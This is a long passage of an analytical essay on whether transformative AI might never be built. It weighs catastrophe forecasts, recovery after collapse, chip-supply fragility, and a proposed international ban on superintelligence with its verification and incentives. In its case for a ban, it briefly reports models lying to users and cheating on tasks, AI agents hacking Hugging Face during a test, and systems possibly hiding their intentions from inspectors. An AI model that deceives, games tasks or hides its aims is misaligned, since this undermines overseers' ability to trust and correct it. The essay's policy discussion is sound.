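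One of Ramani and Wang's arguments could hold however capable AI becomes. People may always pay extra for a human teacher, nurse or musician because human work is scarce. As machines made everything else cheap, spending would shift toward these services, and measured growth could stay slow forever. Farming went through a similar change. It employed most American workers in 1800 and now accounts for about 1% of the economy, although food is still essential. An AI that did all of the world's science in such an economy might never count as transformative by Ramani and Wang's measure, though it would still meet Karnofsky's detailed definition.

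## The view that another catastrophe will come first

A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could end research within a few years, whereas a shrinking population would take centuries. If humanity died out, nobody would ever build transformative AI. If industrial civilization collapsed but some people survived, their descendants might still build it. Collapse would therefore prevent transformative AI only if civilization never recovered, or if every later civilization also collapsed before building it, which Bostrom calls recurrent collapse.

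### Estimates of the danger

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, which AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) describes as a very rough figure. Ord counts any event that kills everyone or permanently destroys humanity's prospects, so a collapse counts only if humanity never recovers. He gives AI 10%, engineered pandemics about 3%, nuclear war 0.1% and all natural disasters together 0.01%. Most of the AI risk concerns systems powerful enough to be transformative already, so those catastrophes would come too late to prevent transformative AI. Excluding AI leaves a risk of about 7% over the century, or 0.07% a year.

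The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a larger exercise, held in 2022. For four months, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) forecast disasters. They worked alone, then in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organizers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy, and hoped the two groups would converge.

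Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters did not agree on the risk of catastrophe. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, defined as an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

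Both sets of numbers may be unreliable. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, where people often discuss such risks. The wording of a question can also greatly change the estimates. When the organizers surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the wording would affect the tournament's participants less, but nobody had tested this on them.

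Ord and the superforecasters disagree about whether engineered pandemics or nuclear war is the larger danger. Ord considers engineered pandemics about 30 times as threatening as nuclear war. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.074% from nuclear war and 0.01% from an engineered pathogen.

The blogger Scott Alexander is much more pessimistic. In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, he estimates that a world without advanced AI has a more than 50% chance of ending up dead or in steep decline within a hundred years, most likely because of synthetic biology. His estimate also includes economic stagnation, falling birth rates and decaying institutions, which later generations might reverse.

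### The race between two hazards

If catastrophe has a constant yearly chance c and transformative AI has a constant yearly chance a, the chance that catastrophe comes first is c/(a + c), the formula used earlier. The chance that neither has happened by year t is exp(−(a + c)t). Multiplying this by c gives the rate at which catastrophe arrives first in that year, and adding this up over all future years gives c/(a + c). With c at 0.1% and a at 5%, this is 0.001/0.051, or about 2%.

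| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Where the figure comes from | AI at 10% a year | AI at 5% | AI at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | Superforecasters: extinction by nuclear war or engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| 0.07% | Ord: every cause except AI | 0.7% | 1.4% | 7% |
| 0.1% | The rate used in earlier examples | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| 0.29% | Experts: a tenth of humanity dies | 3% | 5% | 22% |
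| 0.7% | Alexander: death or steep decline | 7% | 12% | 41% |

The chance that a catastrophe comes first depends only on the ratio between the yearly rates of catastrophe and of transformative AI. If transformative AI is close, a catastrophe has to come very soon to prevent it. At 5% a year, AI has an even chance of arriving within 14 years, and only a 4% chance of not arriving in the 64 years before a war in 2090. But if a permanent ban held the rate for AI at zero, any constant risk of catastrophe would eventually lead to one. Alexander therefore uses his estimate to argue against giving up AI for good, though he still favours short, carefully designed pauses.

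In the table, Ord's and the superforecasters' estimates cover only permanent losses, while those from the experts and Alexander include disasters from which people could recover. For the experts and Alexander, the chance of "never" is therefore the listed percentage multiplied by the chance that the loss is permanent. For example, if there is a 2% chance of collapse and a 10% chance that nobody ever recovers from it, the chance of "never" is 0.2%.

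### Whether anyone would survive

Luisa Rodriguez, who has studied collapse for several research organisations, asked how many people would have to die before the rest died out. She considered three cases: a pandemic that kills half of humanity and leaves buildings and climate intact, a nuclear war that kills 90%, and a combination of nuclear war and biological weapons that kills 99.99%. Even in the last case, about 800,000 people survive, and she thinks extinction within a generation is fairly unlikely. She estimates that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

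Her main argument is that survivors would live in many separate groups. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all of them die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, the chance is 45%, but this assumes that a group as large as a city would almost always die out. A few hundred people in one place could be enough to restore the species.

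The calculation assumes that the groups' fates are independent. A drought in one region would not affect the others, but a pathogen that travelled between groups might, and so might a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight for years. Rodriguez expects even a nuclear winter to affect some places less than others. In the interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), she points to places such as New Zealand, where people could fish, eat seaweed and grow potatoes.

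Survivors would also need the right skills. The men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they lacked the hunting skills that let the Inuit live there. But between one and two billion people already farm mainly to feed themselves. The population could recover quickly, too. At 2.2% a year, the fastest rate the world has seen, 800,000 people would become 8 billion in a little over 400 years.

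### How long rebuilding would take

Florian Jehn (2024) estimates that going from hunting and gathering to modern industry would take about 5,000 years in good conditions, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. He allows roughly 2,000 years to establish farming, 2,500 to develop complex states and 500 to industrialize. The 2,500-year figure has the best support, because it comes from a study of 23 regions whose histories mostly followed the same S-shaped curve, and because complex states arose independently in China, Europe and the Americas.

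The last step, industrialising again, is the least certain, because an industrial revolution has started only once, in Britain. Some historians think that Rome or Song-dynasty China came close. Others think Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture that valued invention. *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse* argues that one case is weak evidence of rarity, since industry spread to other societies within decades, before they had time to invent it themselves. This is a fair point, but it does not show that those societies would have industrialised on their own.

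In a separate draft on recovery, written in 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez begins with a guess that if history ran again, industry would appear about 10,000 years after farming. She then estimates how far the survivors' circumstances would change the pace:

| Circumstance | Speed compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Fewer natural resources, but more materials to salvage | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge in books and memory | 1.1 to 2 times |
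| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All multiplied together | about 3 to 90 times |

Dividing 10,000 years by the combined figures gives a recovery time of 100 to 3,700 years. Most of the speed-up comes from surviving institutions, and Rodriguez calls her view of those very speculative. Without the row for institutions, recovery would run at half to nine times the original speed and take roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years.

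If humanity survived in the meantime, even a recovery that took 18,000 years would only delay transformative AI. Rodriguez uses the yearly natural extinction risk mentioned earlier, one in 870,000, which gives a 99.6% chance of surviving for 3,700 years. She puts the chance of eventual recovery at 97% to 99.99%, a range that includes a pessimistic case in which Britain's industrial revolution came unusually early. If the yearly extinction risk is instead one in 14,000, the upper bound from our own species' shorter record, the chance in the pessimistic case falls to between 32% and 93%.

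These percentages rest on the assumption that survivors would recover given enough time, which may be wrong. Rodriguez describes a trap in which a population grows until its farms can barely feed it. Nobody then risks a harvest on a new method, so farming never improves. When she published the draft more than two years later, she warned that parts of it were probably wrong and that permanent stagnation now seemed somewhat more likely to her. Her main reason was that extreme global warming could make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

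MacAskill also expects recovery. In *What We Owe the Future*, he puts the chance at around 95% with today's natural resources, and around 90% if people have already used up the easily reached fossil fuels. Happier World's *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a video based on his chapter, points out that a catastrophe that killed 99% of people would leave 80 million. That is about as many as lived in 2500 BC, but the survivors would have machines, buildings and written science that nobody had then. Haydn Belfield, who surveyed the subject for the book *How Worlds Collapse*, thinks permanent collapse is unlikely but impossible to rule out. He thinks the more important question is which political systems would dominate a recovered world.

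A society that recovered from a catastrophe might be able to build AI and still refuse to. Rodriguez doubts that hostility to technology would last, because every group of survivors would have to share it for thousands of years. Any group that gave it up would benefit immediately, and nobody would have the advanced weapons and surveillance needed to stop such groups worldwide. Hostility to AI alone might last longer, because people could reject AI and still have tractors and antibiotics.

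### Coal, books and repeated collapse

The first industrial societies burned coal that lay near the surface, and people have since used up much of it. Lewis Dartnell, whose book *The Knowledge* is a guide to rebuilding civilization, thinks an industrial revolution without coal would be very difficult, because making steel, brick and cement takes enormous amounts of heat.

Rodriguez answers that plenty of accessible coal remains. North Antelope Rochelle, a surface mine in the United States, produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice what Britain produced in 1850. Survivors could also make charcoal, which burns hotter than coal, and build water wheels and windmills to generate electricity. Charcoal needs large forests, though, so it would suit a small population better than a large one. The coal argument justifies expecting a slower recovery, but it is a weak reason to expect no recovery,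 because survivors would have these alternatives.

Knowledge would survive better than after earlier collapses. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and Rodriguez counts some 80,000 in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Books there could last for centuries. Physical examples alone are often not enough to recover a technique. Europeans lived among Roman concrete buildings for well over a thousand years without rediscovering how to make the concrete. Small groups can also lose skills that people learn by practice, because most pupils end up slightly worse than their teacher and few end up better. This is how the inhabitants of one group of Pacific islands lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes.

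AI research is more vulnerable than basic science because most of it exists as computer files. Without maintenance, hard drives and memory chips usually fail within decades. A society that took 500 years to recover might learn from books that AI had existed but still have to rediscover how to build it.

Even if people rebuilt civilization once, they also might not be able to do so every time, because each civilization uses up more of the resources that are easiest to obtain. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* calls it reckless to assume that people could rebuild as often as necessary, and Rodriguez agrees that the resources might be enough for only a few recoveries.

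Suppose q is the chance that collapse comes before transformative AI in any one civilization, and r is the chance of recovering from each collapse. If neither changes, then

P(never) = q(1 − r) / (1 − qr)

With q at 2% and r at 90%, this is 0.2%, almost the same as for a single collapse. Repeated collapse matters more if later civilizations are in greater danger than ours. About 80 years separate the first nuclear weapons from the AI models of 2026. If a recovered civilization took as long to get from one to the other, its chance of another catastrophe in that time would be 8% at a yearly risk of 0.1%, but 43% at 0.7%. Earth may stay habitable for another 500 million years, according to MacAskill's *End Notes* to *What We Owe The Future*, which would leave time for many attempts. But if r fell with each attempt as resources ran down, the extra time might not help.

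### Losing the chip factories

A catastrophe could end advanced computing without ending industry in general. Many countries make steel, cement and electricity, and a region that lost its own plants could rebuild them with equipment from elsewhere. Advanced chips depend on far fewer places. TSMC makes most of them, mainly in Taiwan. It prints the finest patterns with machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Each machine makes extreme ultraviolet light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, then directs the light onto the chip with nearly perfect mirrors from the German company Zeiss. The factories also need very pure chemicals and a constant supply of spare parts from specialized firms in several countries.

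A war over Taiwan could destroy much of the world's capacity to make AI chips while most cities, farms and power stations elsewhere kept running. A factory that escaped damage might still have to close if it lost one supplier. David Manheim has proposed that a certain kind of complexity makes technological societies fragile, and chipmaking seems to be a clear example. The Long Now Foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* quotes a similar point, that Roman aqueducts were worthless without a society to maintain them.

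If the rest of industry survived, the loss would probably only delay transformative AI. Many countries make older kinds of chip, and the AI chips already in data centres would work for several more years. Engineers outside Taiwan understand the process, and governments would have an urgent reason to pay them to restore it. Suppose the disaster cut the computing power a dollar buys by a factor of 1,000. If that figure then improved by 49% a year, the recent rate, recovery would take about 17 years. At 10% a year, it would take about 72. Engineers took less than 80 years to get from the first transistor, in 1947, to the chips of 2026, without knowing in advance which methods would work.

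After a full collapse, advanced chips would be among the last technologies to return, because a population of 80 million could hardly support a factory that costs tens of billions of dollars. That obstacle would shrink as the population grew back. The world would lose advanced chips forever only if something kept its population too small or too poor to make them, which would be much the same as a failed recovery.

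### Disasters that AI itself causes

An AI that could wipe out humanity on its own would already be transformative under Karnofsky's rough definition. A less capable system could still contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping a small group design a pathogen or by giving a false warning of a missile attack that led to nuclear war. If extinction or permanent collapse followed, that system would have helped prevent transformative AI from being built.

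It is hard to say how much of the danger is of this kind. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, five times their figure for nuclear war, but that estimate covers AI at every level of ability.

Progress in AI could raise the yearly chances of both catastrophe and transformative AI. If AI tools raised the yearly chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.5% while that of transformative AI stayed at 5%, the chance that catastrophe came first would rise from 2% to 9%. If the tools instead helped people detect new pathogens early and make vaccines faster, that chance would fall. A smaller disaster that killed a million people but left industry intact would not stop AI research by itself, but it might persuade governments to halt it.

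## The view that states will agree to forbid it

Governments could also deliberately prevent transformative AI by agreeing to forbid it. No treaty yet limits how capable an AI system may be, but researchers have drafted one. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks of AI. Most advocates of a ban want to forbid superintelligence rather than transformative AI in general, and would lift the ban once people knew how to build superintelligence safely.

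### The case for a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement, including researchers and public figures.

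Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the reasoning in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence. An AI model's behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers that are set automatically in training, rather than on rules its developers write line by line. Nobody can tell from those numbers why the model made a particular choice or what it would do in an unfamiliar situation. Developers therefore cannot be sure that a model has the goals they intended, a difficulty called the alignment problem. Current models sometimes lie to users and cheat on tasks despite their developers' efforts to prevent this. If a system far more capable than people had the wrong goals, nobody might be able to correct it afterwards.

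Scher and colleagues say many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, assuming AI came to outperform people at every task. The nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, so Scher and colleagues think a 10% risk of extinction easily justifies a halt.

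Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, has taken the argument to a wider public. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama hosted and promoted one of his essays in June 2026. In September, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". One had come that summer, when AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test. FLI's president, Aguirre (2026), responded to that week's United Nations debates in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. He asked every country to license AI developers, make them liable for serious harm and bar those that break basic safety rules from its market. He also wanted a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all AI that improves itself.

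Each country could adopt all of Aguirre's measures on its own. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has to be international, because a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. They estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

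### Jet engines in 1920

The neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun replied to Miotti that this was like banning jet engines in 1920. Nobody knew how to build a jet engine then, so nobody could have written sensible rules for one. Engineers later made jets very safe by building them, studying their failures and improving the design. LeCun expects AI to become safe in the same way.

The comparison works only if people can recover from the failures. A failed engine can bring down one aircraft, and investigators then learn from the wreckage, whereas Miotti and Scher fear a failure that nobody survives to study. A ban in 1920 would also have come 19 years before the first jet aircraft flew in 1939. It is much harder to argue that a ban on superintelligence would be that early now that the best AI model at least matches human professionals on about 41% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor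 Index.

LeCun has argued for years that language models are a dead end and that human-level AI needs a different design. If he is right, a ban would be hard to write well. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement to limit the size of training runs, but they concede that it would fail if someone found a method that needed much less computing power.

Even a permanent version of the ban that campaigners want could also leave some kinds of transformative AI legal. Aguirre still wants "controllable AI tools that drive scientific discovery" and cure diseases. If such tools sped up science enough, they would meet Karnofsky's rough definition of transformative AI. Scher and colleagues would stop AI development earlier, before anyone built an AGI that could automate AI research, which would probably rule out systems that replace human scientists. But they would allow specialized AI such as self-driving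 cars, and enough of these systems together might transform the economy.

### How the draft agreement would work

Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement in November 2025 that would start with the United States and China. The two countries would form an executive council and could later admit other powerful states. Keeping the council small would make the rules easier to change. Other countries could join in return for security and access to AI for permitted uses, and the coalition could put economic sanctions on those that refused.

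The first set of rules limits training compute:

| Size of the training run | Rule | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free to all | Small research models |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | Medium-sized models |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden | DeepSeek-R1 (4 × 10²⁴), Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶) |

People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another the size of Grok 4, whose training used about 500 times as much computing as the limit allows. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous system would take.

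To enforce the limit, the coalition would find and register existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory onwards. Anyone with computing power greater than that of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Running at half speed, 16 H100s would reach the forbidden size after

10²⁴ / (16 × 0.5 × 10¹⁵) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds

or about four years.

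Better algorithms would gradually undermine these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take

10²⁴ / 3ᵗ FLOP

after t years. After five years that is about 4 × 10²¹, which is below the level at which a run needs approval. After ten years it is less than 2 × 10¹⁹, about nine hours' work for a single H100 at half speed. The coalition would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible.

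They therefore propose restricting research as well. States would forbid work that makes general AI more capable or the agreement harder to verify, but would not restrict specialized applications. If this cut the yearly improvement from threefold to 20%, then after ten years, training a model to match today's 10²⁴ FLOP model would still take about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The limits would still weaken, but more slowly, so the council would have to keep lowering the thresholds.

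Inspectors would visit the monitored facilities and check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. The coalition would first restrict exports of chips and chipmaking machines to countries outside the agreement. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, the coalition would turn to diplomacy and sanctions, and then to other ways to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. That wording is broad enough to cover sabotage or military force.

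Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all this at once. They propose starting with measures that build confidence and make AI projects more open to outsiders, then adding restrictions as political support grows. Arms-control agreements have usually developed this way.

Scher and colleagues want the agreement to be temporary, as the word "premature" in their paper's title suggests. They suggest lifting it when alignment researchers have a record of success lasting years, experts agree that the methods work on superintelligence, and governments can control misuse. A single, internationally monitored project might then build superintelligence cautiously. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades and that five years might be too short.

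### What inspectors could check

A ban would be easiest to verify at large computing sites. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP completed in 100 days needs about 23,000 H100s running at half their peak speed. The chips alone would draw about 16 megawatts, so the site would need a large power supply and a lot of cooling. Few companies make such chips, which would make them easier for inspectors to count.

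A run at the proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only about 230 chips for the same 100 days, which would fit in an ordinary building. The lower the limit, the more the agreement depends on knowing where the chips are. The coalition would compare sales records with owners' reports, electricity use and information from whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues insist on tracing the chips already in use, even though new production would soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total.

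Inspectors also have to know whether a registered chip is training a new model or running an old one. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips. Tamper-resistant devices in the chips could later do some of the monitoring and allow owners more freedom, but that technology is still at an early stage.

A ban on research would be much harder to verify, because a new idea can come from a few people with very little equipment. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues find it reassuring that, by their estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this research. Governments could interview these researchers and protect those who reported violations.

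That plan has become weaker since 2025. AI systems now find proofs that human experts had missed for decades, and the draft agreement would leave those systems running. Monitoring human researchers is not enough if existing models can do the forbidden research for anyone who asks. Scher and colleagues warned that once AI could do much of AI development, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. Those controls would be more intrusive. The models' poor judgement in Epoch's research tests suggests that AI has not fully reached that level of ability, but Scher and colleagues claimed only that their agreement would work if governments adopted it soon.

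Monitoring researchers and centralizing computing would also give governments new powers that they could abuse. Scher and colleagues accept this, but reply that an aligned superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivalled power. They propose limiting governments' new powers by defining them narrowly and sharing them among countries. Their reply is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but if it is a century away, people would live under surveillance for generations before the monitoring prevented anything.

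### What governments have agreed so far

In September 2026 American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks, the first such dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the two countries would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

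The White House calls these talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". President Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the title does not mean the talks are about systems beyond human ability. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that neither side had explained which incidents were serious enough to report through the channel. This was still unclear two months later, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what a government should do after a warning. One side might therefore mistake the other's technical accident for an attack.

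Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump opposed any global regulation that could stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to cooperate on keeping AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned no specific safety mechanism. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as adding that American companies needed to keep their lead over China.

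The other initiatives of autumn 2026 involve more countries but are no stricter. At the United Nations in September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. On November 9, six countries and ten companies signed a declaration, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. On November 23, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

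A week later Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. His speech, which the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), set out plans for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The speech's main proposal is a "Manchester Compact", which would call for human oversight, incident reporting and independent safety checks. Britain's AI Security Institute has found that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to the Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

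| Initiative | What it promises or asks for | What it binds anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | Exchange of views on risks and benefits | Hold further talks |
| US–China incident channel | Warnings about serious AI incidents | Set up the channel; no public rules on when to use it |
| Trump–Xi understanding on military AI | Human involvement in major military operations | A political commitment; no inspections announced |
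| Declaration by 22 countries | AI stays under human control | No legal duty |
| Paris Call | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | No deadlines or common limits on risk |
| Guterres's call | A global framework within a year | Nothing unless states negotiate one |
| Manchester Compact | Human oversight, incident reports, independent checks | Nothing yet; still a proposal |

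None of these initiatives limits AI training or stops any project. The incident channel does resemble the confidence-building that Scher and colleagues would start with, and the two governments had no such arrangement a year earlier. But in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in other countries.

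Scher and colleagues also recommend export controls, but against countries outside the agreement. The United States is using them against China, whose cooperation it would need most. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was trying to develop its own. A second supply chain entirely inside China would make it harder for outside inspectors to count the world's chips.

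### Reasons to join and reasons to cheat

Suppose two governments have agreed to stop, and one of them considers secretly building superintelligence. If it succeeds safely, it gains a benefit B. If the project ends in catastrophe, it suffers a loss L. The government believes that the chance of catastrophe is p. As long as the other government keeps its promise, cheating pays only if

(1 − p)B > pL

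If the loss would be nine times as large as the benefit, cheating is worthwhile only when p is below 10%. A government that thinks the risk is higher has no reason to cheat while it trusts the other to stop. If it expects the other to build superintelligence anyway, it will probably join the race, because stopping would forfeit the benefit and give it little protection from the catastrophe. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both governments prefer to stop if each can be sure the other will, and inspections can provide that assurance.

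A government that thinks the risk is below 10% would want to cheat even if it trusted the other side, so the agreement also needs penalties. If inspectors catch a secret project in time with probability q, and other states then impose a penalty S, cheating pays only if

(1 − q) × [(1 − p)B − pL] > qS

For a government that believes p is 5%, the part in square brackets is 0.95B − 0.45B, or 0.5B. If the penalty is also worth 0.5B, inspectors would have to catch at least half of all secret projects to deter that government. With the same penalty, they would have to catch at least 64% to deter a government that believes p is 1%.

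Large training projects need so many chips that inspectors might achieve such rates if the two governments let them in. The bigger obstacle is that both governments must see enough danger to sign. Scher and colleagues wrote that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025, but they thought this would change if leaders understood the risk.

By September 2026 the companies had become more openly worried. According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both announced that month that they were slowing down, though Anthropic's Dario Amodei also warned that it would be dangerous if Chinese companies pulled ahead. Trump downplayed the need to slow down and told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins." Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that the United States and China both wanted to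 avoid a catastrophe, but that it was very difficult for them to take aggressive action together because they valued AI as a means of competing.

The two countries would also give up different things. The United States leads in AI and would lose much of that lead, as Scher and colleagues admit. Although a halt might therefore seem to favour China, China could reasonably see the draft agreement as a way to make its second place permanent, because everyone would keep their existing models and chips, and the best of both are American. Chinese officials do speak more warmly of international rules than American officials do, and in September the foreign ministry said it wanted the United Nations to play a central role, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ* (2026). But they have supported human control of AI in general terms, which is a much smaller concession than admitting foreign inspectors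 to Chinese data centres.

Smaller countries have a simpler reason to join, since they cannot win the race but are still exposed to its dangers. A few rich ones might prefer to stay out and build superintelligence while the great powers held back. To stop them, the coalition would need to cut off their supply of chips quickly and make credible threats of sanctions or force.

Members would also have to worry about a country that left openly. Because the draft agreement leaves existing chips in working order, a large country could expel the inspectors and begin training very soon. Scher and colleagues say that dismantling the chips and the factories that make them would give other states a decade or more to respond. They chose the weaker version because it preserves the benefits of current AI and because governments are more likely to accept it.

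Progress in safety research could strain the agreement too. Suppose governments signed because they estimated a 20% risk of catastrophe, and alignment researchers then reduced it to 5%. In the example above, a government that cheated without being caught would have lost B on average at the start, but would now gain 0.5B. Each government would have more reason to suspect the others, and the council would be under pressure to lift the ban before researchers had eliminated the remaining risk.

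### The chance that a temporary ban becomes permanent

If the agreement worked as Scher and colleagues intend, superintelligence would still be built, after a delay. Suppose the agreement stopped transformative AI completely for 30 years, after which the yearly chance of building it returned to 5%. With a 0.1% yearly risk that civilization ends, the chance that transformative AI is never built would rise from 2% to about 5%.

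The agreement has no fixed end date, however, and the conditions for ending it might never be met. Researchers could find that nobody can reliably align a superintelligence, or keep disagreeing about whether they had succeeded. Governments that followed the draft would then have to keep the ban for as long as civilization lasted, although it was designed in the hope that alignment would be solved.

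## The view that pauses and regulation will harden into a permanent stop

AI development could also stop permanently without any government deciding that it should. Countries might each impose restrictions meant to last a few years, for their own reasons, and then never find a good time to lift them.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio. The letter asked for a pause of "at least 6 months", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. No leading laboratory paused. Astral Codex Ten reports that when researchers and activists debated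 the idea later that year, the organisers could not find anyone to defend a plain six-month pause, though many participants had signed the letter. Most of those who wanted a pause preferred to tie it to a condition, such as the founding of a regulator. Such a pause has no fixed end date and lasts until the condition is met.

### Three routes

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, warned campaigners that they might ask for a short pause and get a very long one. He described three ways this could happen:

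1. Governments pass an open-ended ban because they fear AI in general, as many have done with human cloning.
2. Governments impose a temporary pause and keep extending it, much as Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011 turned into a phase-out.
3. Regulators make the rules so strict that hardly anyone can comply, which is roughly what happened to new nuclear power stations in the United States.

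The third route is a regulatory ratchet, in which governments tighten rules more readily than they loosen them, so AI could be stopped without a vote on a ban. Officials are more likely to face a public inquiry for approving a dangerous system than for holding back a useful one. Scott Alexander compares this with housing in California, where ordinary regulation has come close to stopping construction. He thinks people a century ago would have said that only an extremely competent police state could do that. But unlike a house, an AI model can be built in another country and still be used in California.

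Barnett gave a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no predictable end date would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, compared with a world without them. This is a much weaker claim than predicting a permanent stop, because a delay from 2030 to 2045 would satisfy it, and Barnett says the restrictions need not last forever.

To see how much weaker it is, suppose that the restrictions stop transformative AI completely while they last, and that governments have a constant yearly chance of lifting them. With a 0.1% yearly risk that civilization ends, the formula used earlier gives the chance that civilization ends before governments lift the restrictions. Multiplying that chance by Barnett's estimate gives the chance that the restrictions permanently prevent transformative AI.

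| Yearly chance that governments lift the restrictions | Civilization ends first | Chance of "never" at Barnett's 10% | At his 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 1% | 9% | 0.9% | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 5% | 25% |

The yearly chance of lifting the restrictions matters far more here than the chance that governments impose them.

### Why governments might not lift a pause

Barnett thinks governments would extend a pause by default, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe. A system might hide its intentions even from people who examine it closely. He doubts that companies could provide proof within decades, or perhaps centuries, if the law required it.

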